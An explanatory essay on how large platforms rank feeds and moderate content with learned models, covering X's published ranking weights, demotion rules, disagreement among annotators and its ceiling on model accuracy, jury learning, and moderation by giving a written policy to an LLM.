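# Using machine learning to control large recommendation and content moderation systems

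## How recommendation and moderation systems work, and what it means to control them

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders the items each user of an online platform sees, such as posts in a social media feed, videos, or products in a shop. Content moderation means finding items that break the law or the platform's own rules, then removing them or showing them to fewer people. The largest platforms handle so much material that they have little choice but to do much of both jobs with learned models, which are programs that get their behaviour from patterns in past data instead of from rules an engineer wrote.

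The companies that run these systems want control over them, as do users, regulators and outside researchers. Learned models may make that control easier or harder, depending on the details of how the systems work.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

*Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a report for the British regulator Ofcom, describes five steps that most large recommenders follow. The platform takes its inventory of content, filters out what violates its moderation policies, picks candidates that the user may care about, ranks them by predicted interest, and partly re-orders the result so that neighbouring items are not all alike. The details differ between platforms. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest to study because it has published much of the code behind its For You feed, first in 2023 and again in several later releases.

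The system first gathers candidate posts, because scoring every post on the platform for every user with a large model would take too much computation. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X released in 2025 and reported a pool of about 1,700 posts per request. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a separate model finds the rest among posts from other accounts. According to the description that accompanies X's code (X, 2026), one half of this model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, the other half does the same for each post, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Simple filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. A post that isn't retrieved or is filtered out cannot appear, even if it would have scored well later.

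Next, for each candidate, a ranking model estimates a separate probability for each way the user might react, such as a like, reply, repost, click, mute, block or report. X lists fifteen of these reactions, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an informal, AI-assisted walkthrough of the August 2026 code, counts about sixty. Users' actual reactions (clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time) are called engagement, and the model learns from them. X's model scores each candidate independently, so a post's score for a given user doesn't depend on what else is in the batch.

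The software then combines the probabilities into one number, the ranking score:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the reaction)

Reactions that the platform wants have positive weights, and reactions such as blocking have negative ones. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) makes a useful distinction between predicting the reactions and setting their weights. One can check the predictions against what users go on to do, but no data can show that the weights are correct, because they are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. X gave a reply a weight of 13.5 in 2023 and 5.0 in August 2026.

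Two posts are enough to show how much rides on that judgement.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.02 = **0.12** | 0.10 + 0.10 = **0.20** |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.05 = **0.10** | 0.05 + 0.25 = **0.30** |

With equal weights, A comes first. Raising the weight on replies to 5 puts B first, even though the model's predictions about the user stay the same. The order switches at a reply weight of about 1.67, where the two scores are equal, so moving the weight from 1.6 to 1.7 reverses the order, but moving it from 2 to 5 has no effect on this pair. A real feed contains many such pairs that switch at different weights, which is one reason it is hard to predict what a new weight will do.

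As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out, the weights apply to the probability that this viewer will like or report the post, not to counts of likes or reports. The probability of a report is normally tiny, so it needs a large weight to have any effect. After the August 2026 release, people mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes because they divided the weight on reports (-234) by the weight on likes (0.5).

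The last step is re-ordering. In the August 2026 code, on the same informal reading, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, so that one busy account does not fill the screen. Posts from strangers keep 75%. These multipliers can stack. Bekavac and Mayer found that, under the default values in the 2025 code, a stranger's reply had its score multiplied by 0.75 twice, which left 56.25% of the original.

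### From a written rule to a decision about a post

To moderate content, a platform first writes a policy that describes in ordinary language what users may not post. A model then gives each item a score, which can be read as the estimated probability that the item breaks the policy. The platform acts on items that score above a threshold it chooses. Human reviewers handle cases that are too uncertain or too serious to leave to the model, and users can appeal decisions they think are wrong.

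*Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes Meta's version of this sequence. Staff write the policies, train the models and measure their performance. Before a new model makes real decisions, Meta compares its judgements with those of its most experienced reviewers, and it says it deploys the model only after it has consistently beaten the existing methods. People make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta reports that one of its systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It gives no sample sizes and doesn't explain how it counted mistakes, so outsiders can't check these figures.

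A written policy says what is forbidden, but not how sure the company must be that a post breaks the rules before it acts. People set that threshold by deciding which errors to accept. A lower threshold catches more rule-breaking posts but also more innocent ones, a trade-off that moderation teams track with precision and recall. Two platforms with identical policies and the same model could therefore remove very different amounts of material if their thresholds differ.

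### Where the two pipelines meet

A platform can use a moderation score to remove an item or to demote it, which means showing it to fewer people. Platforms often demote what Howard and colleagues call borderline content, harmful material that comes very close to being illegal or against the platform's rules but that the platform does not judge to be either.

Suppose the moderation model estimates a 60% chance that post B breaks a rule, and the platform only removes posts above 90%. Instead of removing B, the platform multiplies its ranking score by 0.4, the estimated chance that the post is innocent. B drops from 0.30 to 0.12, and A, still at 0.20, leads again, cancelling the effect of the reply weight. Under this rule, A overtakes B once the estimated chance of a violation passes one third, so an error that raises the estimate from 30% to 40% can change which post the user sees first.

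Demoting a post by multiplying its score by a number between 0 and 1 backfires if the score is negative, which can happen when the post's predicted blocks and reports outweigh its predicted likes. For example, multiplying −0.10 by 0.4 raises the score to −0.04, which promotes the post. According to the reading of X's August 2026 code in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system avoids negative totals by squeezing such scores into a narrow band just above zero before applying the later multipliers.

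The simplest way to connect moderation to ranking is to demote posts with a visible multiplier. X also runs visibility checks after ranking, which can remove a post altogether. According to the informal reading of the August code, 50 posts survive the ranking and 35 reach the screen, with the surplus covering whatever the late checks remove. Twenty-six of these checks do not apply when the viewer follows the author. This is reasonable because wrongly removing a stranger's post does the viewer little harm, while wrongly removing a followed author's post hides something the viewer asked for. X may therefore restrict a post for other viewers but not for the author's followers.

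A moderation label can also enter the ranking model as another input for predicting reactions. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen labels per post that came from Grok, X's large language model (LLM). An LLM learns from large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. The labels fed four filters, one score multiplier and the ranking model, but the whole layer was off by default in the published version, and the researchers could not tell from the code whether X had turned it on. A person can read a multiplier of 0.4 and argue with it, but the effect of a label used as an input to a learned model depends on everything else the model has learned and may differ between users.

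Users may never find out that one of their posts was demoted, because the post is still there. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called this a major transparency problem in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute after the 2023 release. In August 2026, X began testing a partial remedy that lets a randomly chosen group of users look up the labels on their own accounts and recent posts (Kumari, 2026, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*).

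### Predicting a system and controlling it

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes platforms in the terms control engineers use for anything that changes over time. The state is whatever carries over from one moment to the next, such as a user's tastes and habits or what the recommender's model has learned so far. An input acts on the state, and an output is a result that others can record. Recommended posts are an input to the user, and the user's clicks, purchases and viewing time are outputs. Feedback is the process by which those outputs become training data and change the next recommendations. Creators are also part of this feedback loop, because they notice what gets attention and make more of it.

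The worked example left out feedback by holding the probability of a reply to post B at 0.05 while the weight changed. On a live platform, a heavier weight on replies puts more posts that provoke replies into feeds. Some users start to reply more often, others tire of arguments and open the app less, and the next version of the model trains on that behavior. The probability will not stay at 0.05, because changing the ranking formula also changes how users behave and the data the model learns from.

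Predictability and controllability are different properties that are easy to confuse. Predictability is how accurately one can forecast the effect of a change to the system before making it. Controllability is whether a given party can use the levers it has to move an outcome to a chosen level and keep it there.

People can predict how a system will behave without being able to control it. Anyone who reads X's published weights can work out that a higher reply weight would favour post B, but readers cannot change the weight. Similarly, a company may know from experience that scam posts multiply on its platform before a holiday, but have no setting that keeps them at the level it wants.

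A company can also control a system without predicting its behavior well, if it measures the results often. In 2023 Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between 2 and 4. Narayanan warned against reading this as a two- to fourfold increase in reach. The score affects reach through the loop between users and algorithm, so the real increase could be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post. Only the company could know, and only if it had run an A/B test, in which random groups of users get different versions of the product. But a company that wanted subscribers to have exactly twice the reach could raise the multiplier a little, measure the effect, and keep adjusting until reach had doubled.

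A lever gives control only over the outcome being measured, which is why steering tends to go wrong. A team that wants more conversation raises the weight on replies and gets more replies. The formula counts replies but ignores their tone, so an insult counts as much as a kind word, and quarrels may increase along with conversation while the team's chart shows a success. A lever may also work well on its own target but barely affect another outcome. In a simulation of X's 2023 algorithm, Li and Gao found that re-tuning the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility sources, and sometimes widened it. Calling a recommender "controllable" therefore means little without specifying which outcome is to be controlled and by whom.

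### Who holds which levers

The platform has the most control. It writes the policy, sets the thresholds and multipliers, chooses where candidates come from, picks the weights and decides what data the models train on. It can also change these quickly and without outsiders seeing. X's 2025 code contained 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of zero. Bekavac and Mayer explain that the real values are supplied while the system is running and can differ between groups of users in an experiment. X could therefore change its feed substantially without changing its published code. The platform cannot set how users react or what creators choose to post, and every outcome it cares about depends on those.

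The same menus give users two different kinds of control. Blocking or muting an account, or muting a keyword, filters out matching posts, and the user can be fairly sure of the result. Pressing "not interested" only gives the model a new example. This should lower the predicted appeal of similar posts, but the user does not learn which posts count as similar or how much one press changes the predictions. A few platforms also offer a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no learned ranking. This feed is easy to predict, but Howard and colleagues note that it favours people who post often and people in nearby time zones.

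LLMs may give users another way to control a recommender, by telling it what to show. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, lists steering by conversation among the main opportunities that LLMs bring to recommendation. It also lists new risks, including more ways for outsiders to manipulate the results by tampering with the text that describes an item.

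Regulators and researchers cannot change a platform's feed directly. Regulators rely on legal duties and fines. The strongest current example is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which puts its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and give vetted researchers access to internal data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for three breaches, which concerned the design of its paid checkmark, its advertising archive and its handling of researchers' access to data, rather than how it ranks posts.

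Researchers can run an audit, which is a test of a system's behaviour by someone who does not run it. Their power is indirect, since others may or may not act on what they find. How much they can find depends heavily on what the company shares. Bekavac and Mayer listed 13 places where the 2025 code relied on a model, list or setting that X had withheld, including the ranking weights. X has since published weights. It also let outside researchers train and run its scoring model before the August 2026 release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Kumari reports that X did not release the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, because spammers and other bad actors would use them to evade those rules. That concern is fair, but without those systems an outsider who can study how a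 label affects a post's reach still cannot check whether the post deserved the label.

### The model as tool and as problem

Learned models have been replacing the hand-written parts of these systems. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its ranking and now relies on a model based on Grok. Models from the same family also label posts for moderation. This improves control in one respect, because an LLM can at least try to apply a two-page harassment policy to a sarcastic reply, which a list of banned words cannot do, and it can do this for every post within seconds. A platform that could previously only count clicks can now describe a kind of content in words and have the system show less of it.

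But someone must also predict and control how the learned model itself behaves. Bekavac and Mayer found no definition in the 2025 code of what Grok should treat as "slop" or "low quality"; the code received Grok's verdict and acted on it. Those verdicts can change when the model changes. Suppose that in the example of posts A and B, with the reply weight at 5 and B demoted to 0.12, the company retrains its moderation model, and the new version puts B's chance of breaking the rule at 30% instead of 60%. B now keeps 0.7 of its original score, which comes to 0.21, and moves back above A, which scores 0.20. The new estimate may be better or worse than the old one, but the feed has changed even though the policy and weights are the same and no one decided to change it. A platform that uses a learned model to control its system must therefore control the model too, and the central question is whether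 the control it gains is worth that added difficulty.

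## Deciding what counts as harmful content

A moderation model learns from posts that people have labelled. Before training one, someone has to turn "harmful" into a question that a person can answer by looking at a post. People often disagree on the answer, and training the model cannot determine who is right.

### Illegal, against the rules, or too much of it

Legislatures and courts decide what content is illegal, and their decisions differ by country. Denying the Holocaust, for example, is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States. A platform has to apply the law of each country it serves, usually without a court ruling on the post in question.

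Other content is lawful but breaks the platform's own rules, as nudity and most spam do on many services. The company writes these rules and can change them, so whether a label is correct depends on the version of the policy.

Platforms also carry material that they allow and do not want to remove, but that may be harmful in large amounts. For example, a single video about dieting is unobjectionable and may even help the viewer, but watching several hundred in a week may do harm.

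The single label "harmful" mixes up posts that are illegal, posts that break a policy, and posts that a viewer sees too much of. Judging whether a post is illegal requires applying the law to that post, and judging whether it breaks the rules requires comparing it with the policy, but whether a viewer is seeing too much of something depends on what else they have seen.

### Four posts that are hard to label

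A comedian writes a post in the voice of a bigot to mock him. Read literally, the post could be sincere, and a rater who has never heard of the comedian has little evidence of whether it is. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which raters from different countries disagreed about hate speech partly because they read sarcasm differently.

Chance and colleagues studied reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves as a sign of solidarity. They had 21 members of the targeted groups label posts containing one of three slurs, with 100 posts for each slur. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three groups of raters scored 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21. Specifying that the post's author belonged to the group hardly improved agreement. The exact figures mean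 little because each slur had only six to nine untrained raters, most of them recruited through networks for AI researchers, but the results count against the idea that a community has one view which its members can report.

A content policy can leave gaps. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language" that does not settle whether people may quote such language to educate others. Quoting an insult to condemn it raises a similar question.

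A woman recovering from anorexia might post an old photograph of herself, give her lowest weight, and write that today she ate breakfast without crying. The same photograph and number could appear in a post that urges others to starve. If the rule forbids promoting eating disorders, raters have to judge her purpose, and most would probably leave the post up. A ban on stating very low weights is easier to apply, but it would remove her post. The post may also help her and harm a reader who treats the number as a target, so even a rater who knew everything about her might not be able to decide whether it counts as harmful.

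### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

A team can ask its raters to give their own view, which is called descriptive labelling, or to apply a fixed rule whether or not they agree with it, which is called prescriptive labelling. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that the team should choose between them deliberately.

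To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question and guidance | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Whether the post meets the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
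| Control | Whether the post meets the criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The last column matters because 74% agreement is only slightly better than chance. Raters who answered at random, but with the same overall proportions of yes and no, would have agreed about 67% of the time.

Descriptive labels work as a survey of raters' opinions. They show which posts people dispute and which groups see them differently, and a company can use them to estimate how many users would object to a decision. They are a poor basis for enforcing a policy because raters may apply different standards. Prescriptive labels suit a company that wants its model to apply one rule everywhere. When raters disagree, the company can investigate whether someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. Outsiders who can read the guidelines can also dispute them, which is hard to do with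 raters' private opinions.

Members of the control group were given only a short rule, and they agreed no more than people giving their personal opinion, which suggests that having a definition is not enough. A dataset made this way neither surveys opinion properly nor encodes a policy, and Röttger and colleagues believe that most datasets in the field are like this.

### What raters bring with them

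When raters give their own view, their ratings depend more on their beliefs than on their demographic group. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and answer questions about their attitudes. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57), a correlation that accounts for about a third of the variation between raters. Those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to rate the same posts as more racist (r = 0.53). Race mattered less, with Black raters giving these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters 3.59. A team that balanced its raters by race alone would therefore have missed much of the variation.

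The first study used only 15 hand-picked posts. In a second study, closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. The associations were in the same direction but weaker. More conservative raters were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, so changing who rates posts can change which users' posts a model removes.

Most of this research used English. In recent datasets in other languages, agreement between raters varies widely by language, for reasons that are hard to separate. *AfriHate* (2025), which covers 15 African languages, reports chance-corrected agreement between 0.46 and 0.81. Some of the high values, including those for Hausa and Zulu, may be due to easier posts rather than clearer standards, because posts were filtered before labelling. *POLAR* (2025) gave raters standardised guidelines in every language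 it covered but still found uneven agreement, partly because some terms have no equivalent across cultures. Indonesian raters who checked test sentences for *SEAHateCheck* (2026) reported that certain insults do not translate.

Money is also part of the explanation. Participants interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* (2025) said that companies have always underfunded labelling in languages from less profitable regions. One who had worked at a social media company recalled that it had two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring. With so few people, a company cannot tell whether its raters disagree because the culture is divided or because they are overworked.

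### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose raters agree fully on 70% of posts and split 60 to 40 on the remaining 30%. A model must give one answer per post, and the best it can do is to give the majority's answer every time. Its agreement with a rater picked at random is then

0.70 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88

No model can match individual raters' labels more than 88% of the time, regardless of its size or how much data it learns from, because the other 12% of labels come from raters who disagree with the majority. Two raters picked at random agree only 85.6% of the time overall, because they match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on posts that split raters 60/40. A model can therefore appear to beat human raters by always predicting the majority label.

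This model scores 100% if the team instead compares it with the majority labels. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues measured this gap on real data in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021). Their largest dataset came from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and held 1.8 million comments. Between four and ten people had rated each comment as toxic or not.

The researchers first had to separate real differences of opinion from slips, such as a tired rater pressing the wrong button. In about 100,000 cases, the same person had rated the same comment twice. If each answer has a probability p of departing from that person's usual answer, the two answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). In one band of contested comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives p = 0.176. Correcting for these slips changes a 60 to 40 split in that band to roughly 65 to 35. In the example above, the correction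 would raise the ceiling only from 88% to 89.5%, so most of the disagreement remains.

Gordon and colleagues then scored an imaginary model that always gives the majority's answer. They used ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The imaginary model scores 1 against the majority labels but only 0.73 against the raters' individual views. Its recall was 0.49, which means the majority disagreed about half the time when a person held the settled view that a comment was toxic. A real model built on a popular design scored 0.97 against the majority labels and also 0.73 against individuals, so predicting the majority's answer more accurately would barely improve its score against individuals.

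The 0.73 ceiling depends on the method used to estimate slips, and a second method gave 0.81. But the same correction barely changed the results for deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses, where the ceiling stayed at 99.7%, so the low ceiling for harmful content comes from the subject matter.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports a case close to the worked example. Three native speakers labelled each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic as sexist or not. They were unanimous on 65.9% of the comments and split two to one on the rest, so the best possible model would agree with a randomly chosen labeller 88.6% of the time (0.659 + 0.341 × 2/3). The highest possible agreement with the public is probably lower, because three people can agree by chance. If a fifth of all speakers would call a comment sexist, three speakers chosen at random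 would still be unanimous about it 52% of the time.

Models do worst where people disagree. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested a general-purpose LLM and two smaller models they had trained on the labels. The models got 30–45% of the contested comments wrong, compared with 9–23% of those on which raters were unanimous. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a similar drop in performance, of more than 22 percentage points, on HateXplain, a widely used hate speech dataset whose raters could call a post hateful, offensive or normal. In that dataset, 42.6% of the disagreement was between "hateful" and "offensive", the distinction a platform has to make if it removes hate speech but tolerates rudeness.

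It would help if the model could at least pick out contested posts and send them to human reviewers. None of the models Bazaid and Zubiaga tested identified contested posts reliably. The best scored 0.67 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while a simple program that looks only at which words occur scored about 0.6.

### Choosing whose view to follow

When people disagree about what is harmful, a model can't match everyone's judgments, but the team building it can choose whose judgments it follows. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for doing this. Its model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The operator specifies the makeup of a jury, for instance six women and six men with a set mix of ethnic backgrounds. The system repeatedly draws juries of raters who fit that description, averages the predicted ratings within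 each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

Jury learning lets people choose whose judgments a classifier predicts. In one study, 18 moderators of online communities used it to compose juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-white members in their juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large. The change in membership reversed 14% of the classifications. In the old model, the make-up of the rating pool had determined these classifications without anyone deciding that it should.

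It is less clear whether predicting individual raters also makes a model more accurate. The jury system predicted the combined ratings better than a standard model, with an average error of 0.27 against 0.41. However, in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a model with a separate output for each rater widened the accuracy gap between agreed and disputed posts to 28 points, and Bazaid and Zubiaga found no clear gain in predicting the majority label. The better reason to use a jury is that it lets the operator choose whose standard applies. That only works if the dataset includes enough raters from the groups the operator wants on the jury, and the results of Chance and colleagues suggest that a few people cannot represent a community.

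### How far a narrow rule goes

A company might reply that it only needs a rule that different people apply in the same way, even if they disagree about what is harmful or whether the rule is a good one, much as referees do with offside. Large platforms already take this approach. According to *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for applying written policies, companies intend their frontline policies to be "black and white codes" that leave reviewers almost no discretion, with instructions on when to escalate a difficult case.

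Röttger and colleagues' experiment supports the reply. A model that follows the majority agrees with a random rater at least as often as two raters agree with each other, so their figures for agreement between raters put bounds on the highest agreement a model can reach with a random rater. This ceiling is between about 74% and 85% for raters who gave their own view, and between about 94% and 97% for those with detailed guidelines. The lower figure in each range applies if every disputed post splits the raters evenly, and the higher one if all posts are equally disputed. For a company, raising the ceiling this much is well worth the trouble of writing long guidelines.

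Raters can disagree even when their guidelines are detailed. Bazaid and Zubiaga's guidelines described eight types of sexism and five types of comment that might be mistaken for it, with examples in each dialect and pairs of similar comments in which only one was sexist. On hidden test items with clear answers, the raters averaged 98.3%, so they were paying attention and understood the task. They still disagreed on 34% of comments, and one of the Moroccan raters called 33% of comments sexist while another called 55% sexist. This is probably because the rule was broad. It covered anything that reinforces stereotypes about women, and people have to decide for themselves what does.

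Narrower rules cause mistakes of their own, because each exception for satire or quotation adds a clause that can change the correct answer. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) asked people to judge images under a supplied policy and ignore their personal preferences. It reports that they easily misjudged cases where a small clause changed the correct answer.

Some policies are vague on purpose. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) argues that loosely worded principles let moderators handle unforeseen situations, but also permit more than one defensible decision on the same post. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found such cases when it tested two models on the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. When one model labelled a post "rude" and the other labelled it "safe", the human judges agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. The judges could also answer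 "both" or "neither", so 40% is not as low as it would be for a yes-or-no question, but it shows that the written policy had not settled how to classify these posts.

When raters disagree, the right response depends on the cause. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes. Mistakes call for training and quality checks, unclear wording calls for redrafting the rule, and differences in values call for a decision about whose values will count. A majority vote hides the cause. A modest improvement is to let raters record that the rule does not decide the case, as *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) does with its "underdetermined" label. The policy team can then use those posts to see where the rule needs redrafting.

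A rule can also be consistent and still wrong. "Remove every post that contains this slur" would produce nearly complete agreement between raters and a very accurate model, but it would also remove posts that reclaim the slur or quote it to criticize it. A narrow rule makes the model more predictable and gives the company firmer control over what it takes down. It also moves the dispute about harm to the people who draft the rule, where outsiders can see it more easily.

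### Harm that lies in the sequence

Many posts can cause harm together even if none would alone, and a rule that judges each post separately will miss this harm however accurate it is. Suppose a 15-year-old watches 200 short videos in an evening, and 150 of them are about losing weight. None breaks a rule. Suppose also that the first 20 weight-loss videos do nothing to her and the damage starts after that. Each video has one label, which is the same whether it is the fifth she sees or the hundred-and-fiftieth. Labeling these videos harmful would remove them for everyone, including people who would have watched one and moved on, while labeling them harmless would let her see all 150. Better raters would not help, because they could all correctly judge each video to be fine.

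Harassment can consist of messages that are each only mildly rude, as when a hundred people each send someone one reply. A participant interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* had worked with women who receive such comments, and said the women could recognise messages as part of a broader pattern of harassment aimed at Indian women. A rater who sees one message at a time cannot recognise that pattern.

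The platform can instead label videos by topic, count how many each user has seen on a given topic, and limit that number when it re-orders the feed. This moves the job from the moderation model to the recommender. It also tolerates labelling errors fairly well. If the topic model recognises 80% of weight-loss videos and the limit is 20, the user will see about 25, which is a much smaller failure than leaving up one in five illegal posts.

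The limit is hard to choose because raters cannot determine it by looking at videos. It depends on how seeing many of them affects people, and measuring that requires studies that compare viewers who saw different amounts. The effect may be very different for someone with a history of anorexia than for someone training for a marathon.

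## Turning a written policy into a moderation model

Once a platform has settled on a rule, it needs a program that can apply the rule to millions of posts. Until recently, platforms did this by paying people to label examples and training a model on the labels. They can now also give an LLM the rule in ordinary language and change what gets removed by editing the text. The edit takes effect immediately, but its consequences are harder to predict than they seem from the wording.

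### Training a classifier for one rule

A classifier is a model that sorts items into fixed categories, such as "harassment" and "not harassment". *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025) describes the usual way to build one. Staff turn the policy into guidelines, and annotators use them to label posts. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model contains patterns learned from the labelled posts, not the text of the policy.

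Training a classifier takes thousands of labelled posts, but the resulting model is fast and cheap to run. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* promotes an alternative, but acknowledges that a classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better on the task it was trained for.

Classifiers do much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado et al., 2024) tested eight popular, freely available models for detecting toxic text. The best was right 83% of the time on new examples from the dataset it was trained on, but only 58–68% of the time on three other datasets. The researchers had picked hard datasets, and the raters behind each one probably defined "toxic" differently.

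Changing a rule makes some of the old labels wrong, and replacing them takes a lot of work. Annotators in *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled about 25 items an hour from scratch, or 90 when an LLM proposed a label first. At those rates, labelling 10,000 posts takes 400 hours from scratch or about 110 with LLM proposals. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old data is often impractical, in which case the model learns from a mixture of labels made under the old and new rules.

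### Giving the policy to an LLM

An LLM needs no labelled examples of the rule. The platform sends it a text, called a prompt, that contains an instruction, the policy and the post, and the LLM returns a label. Palla and colleagues call this method policy-as-prompt.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested foundation models on 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts, of which the researchers judged 27 to be violations. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, caught 67% of the violations (its recall), and 55% of the posts it flagged were violations (its precision). Bluesky's own system had perfect precision but caught only 12% of the violations. Gemini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.60, and Bluesky's was 0.22.

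Each of the 27 violations changes recall by almost four points, so small gaps between models mean little. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers used the rules of Hive, whose software does part of Bluesky's labelling. The models and the moderators may therefore not have been applying quite the same policy.

The LLMs' decisions did change with the policy text. Giving them detailed rules instead of bare label definitions roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Llama Guard, an LLM that Meta had trained further on a fixed list of harms, did not respond this way. It scored 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the model it was built from, and supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Training a model heavily on one definition of harm can apparently make it worse at following another.

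The main drawback is price. Running the two commercial models over the benchmark's roughly 4,000 posts cost between $17 and $63 per run, or about 0.4 to 1.6 cents per post. At those rates, a platform with a million posts a day would pay roughly $4,000 to $16,000 daily. Gemma 4, a free model with 31 billion parameters, processed about 49 posts with images per minute under the full policy. At that speed, one copy would process about 70,000 posts a day, so a million posts a day would need about 14 copies.

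The researchers also tried replacing the policy with past moderation decisions. The best version scored 0.59, about the same as the written policy, but tripled the cost of the commercial models.

### What one added clause does

Suppose a platform's entire harassment rule is "Remove posts that insult another user." The moderation team looks at three borderline posts, finds that the rule removes a friendly birthday message, and adds "Insults made as a joke are allowed."

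| Post | What the team wants | Original rule, read literally | With the added clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Happy birthday, you useless old idiot. Dinner's on me." | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| B. "Nobody in this class likes you, you useless idiot. Just kidding!" | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| C. "This is the woman who got my brother fired. You all know what to do." | Remove | Keep | Keep |

The clause correctly exempts A, but it also exempts B because B's author called it a joke. C contains no insult, so both versions miss it. Each version gets one of the three posts right, so a team that tracked only accuracy would conclude that the edit had done nothing.

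The team could try again with "Insults are allowed if the post is plainly affectionate", which separates A from B, but bullies could then add "love you really" to their insults. The team would need another sentence to catch C, perhaps one that bans urging people to act against someone, and that might also remove a post asking neighbours to email their councillor.

Each of these attempts takes minutes with an LLM, whereas changing a classifier would require someone to find the joking insults among thousands of training posts, decide how to label each one and retrain the model. This is a strong argument for plain-language rules. But the people relabelling the posts would have come across ones like B and noticed the problem, while a team can edit a prompt without looking at any posts.

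### Small models that follow any policy

A platform may want editable rules without paying for a large LLM. *CoPE* describes a 9-billion-parameter model that the company Zentropi built with Stanford researchers and released in December 2025. The model takes any written policy and a post, and returns 1 or 0.

The team deliberately repeated posts in the training data with opposite labels, so a post could appear once with a strict policy and the label "violation", and again with a lenient policy and the label "no violation". Knowing only what harassment usually looks like would get one of the two wrong, so the model has to use the policy text. The team wrote a moderate policy for each of seven kinds of harm, then four stricter or looser versions of each. In some areas they made further small changes, such as removing one protected group, which gave 15 to 25 policies per area.

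To label posts under so many policies, the team had an LLM reword each policy without changing its meaning. A tool based on GPT-4 labelled the same posts under both wordings, and people reviewed only the posts where the labels differed. If the labels differed too often, the team treated the policy as ambiguous and rewrote it.

The tests used posts and policy versions that the team kept out of training. The figures are F1 scores in percent, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for comparison.

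| Type of content | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own test set | 91 | 87 |
| Hate speech, outside test set (Ethos) | 84 | 84 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 |

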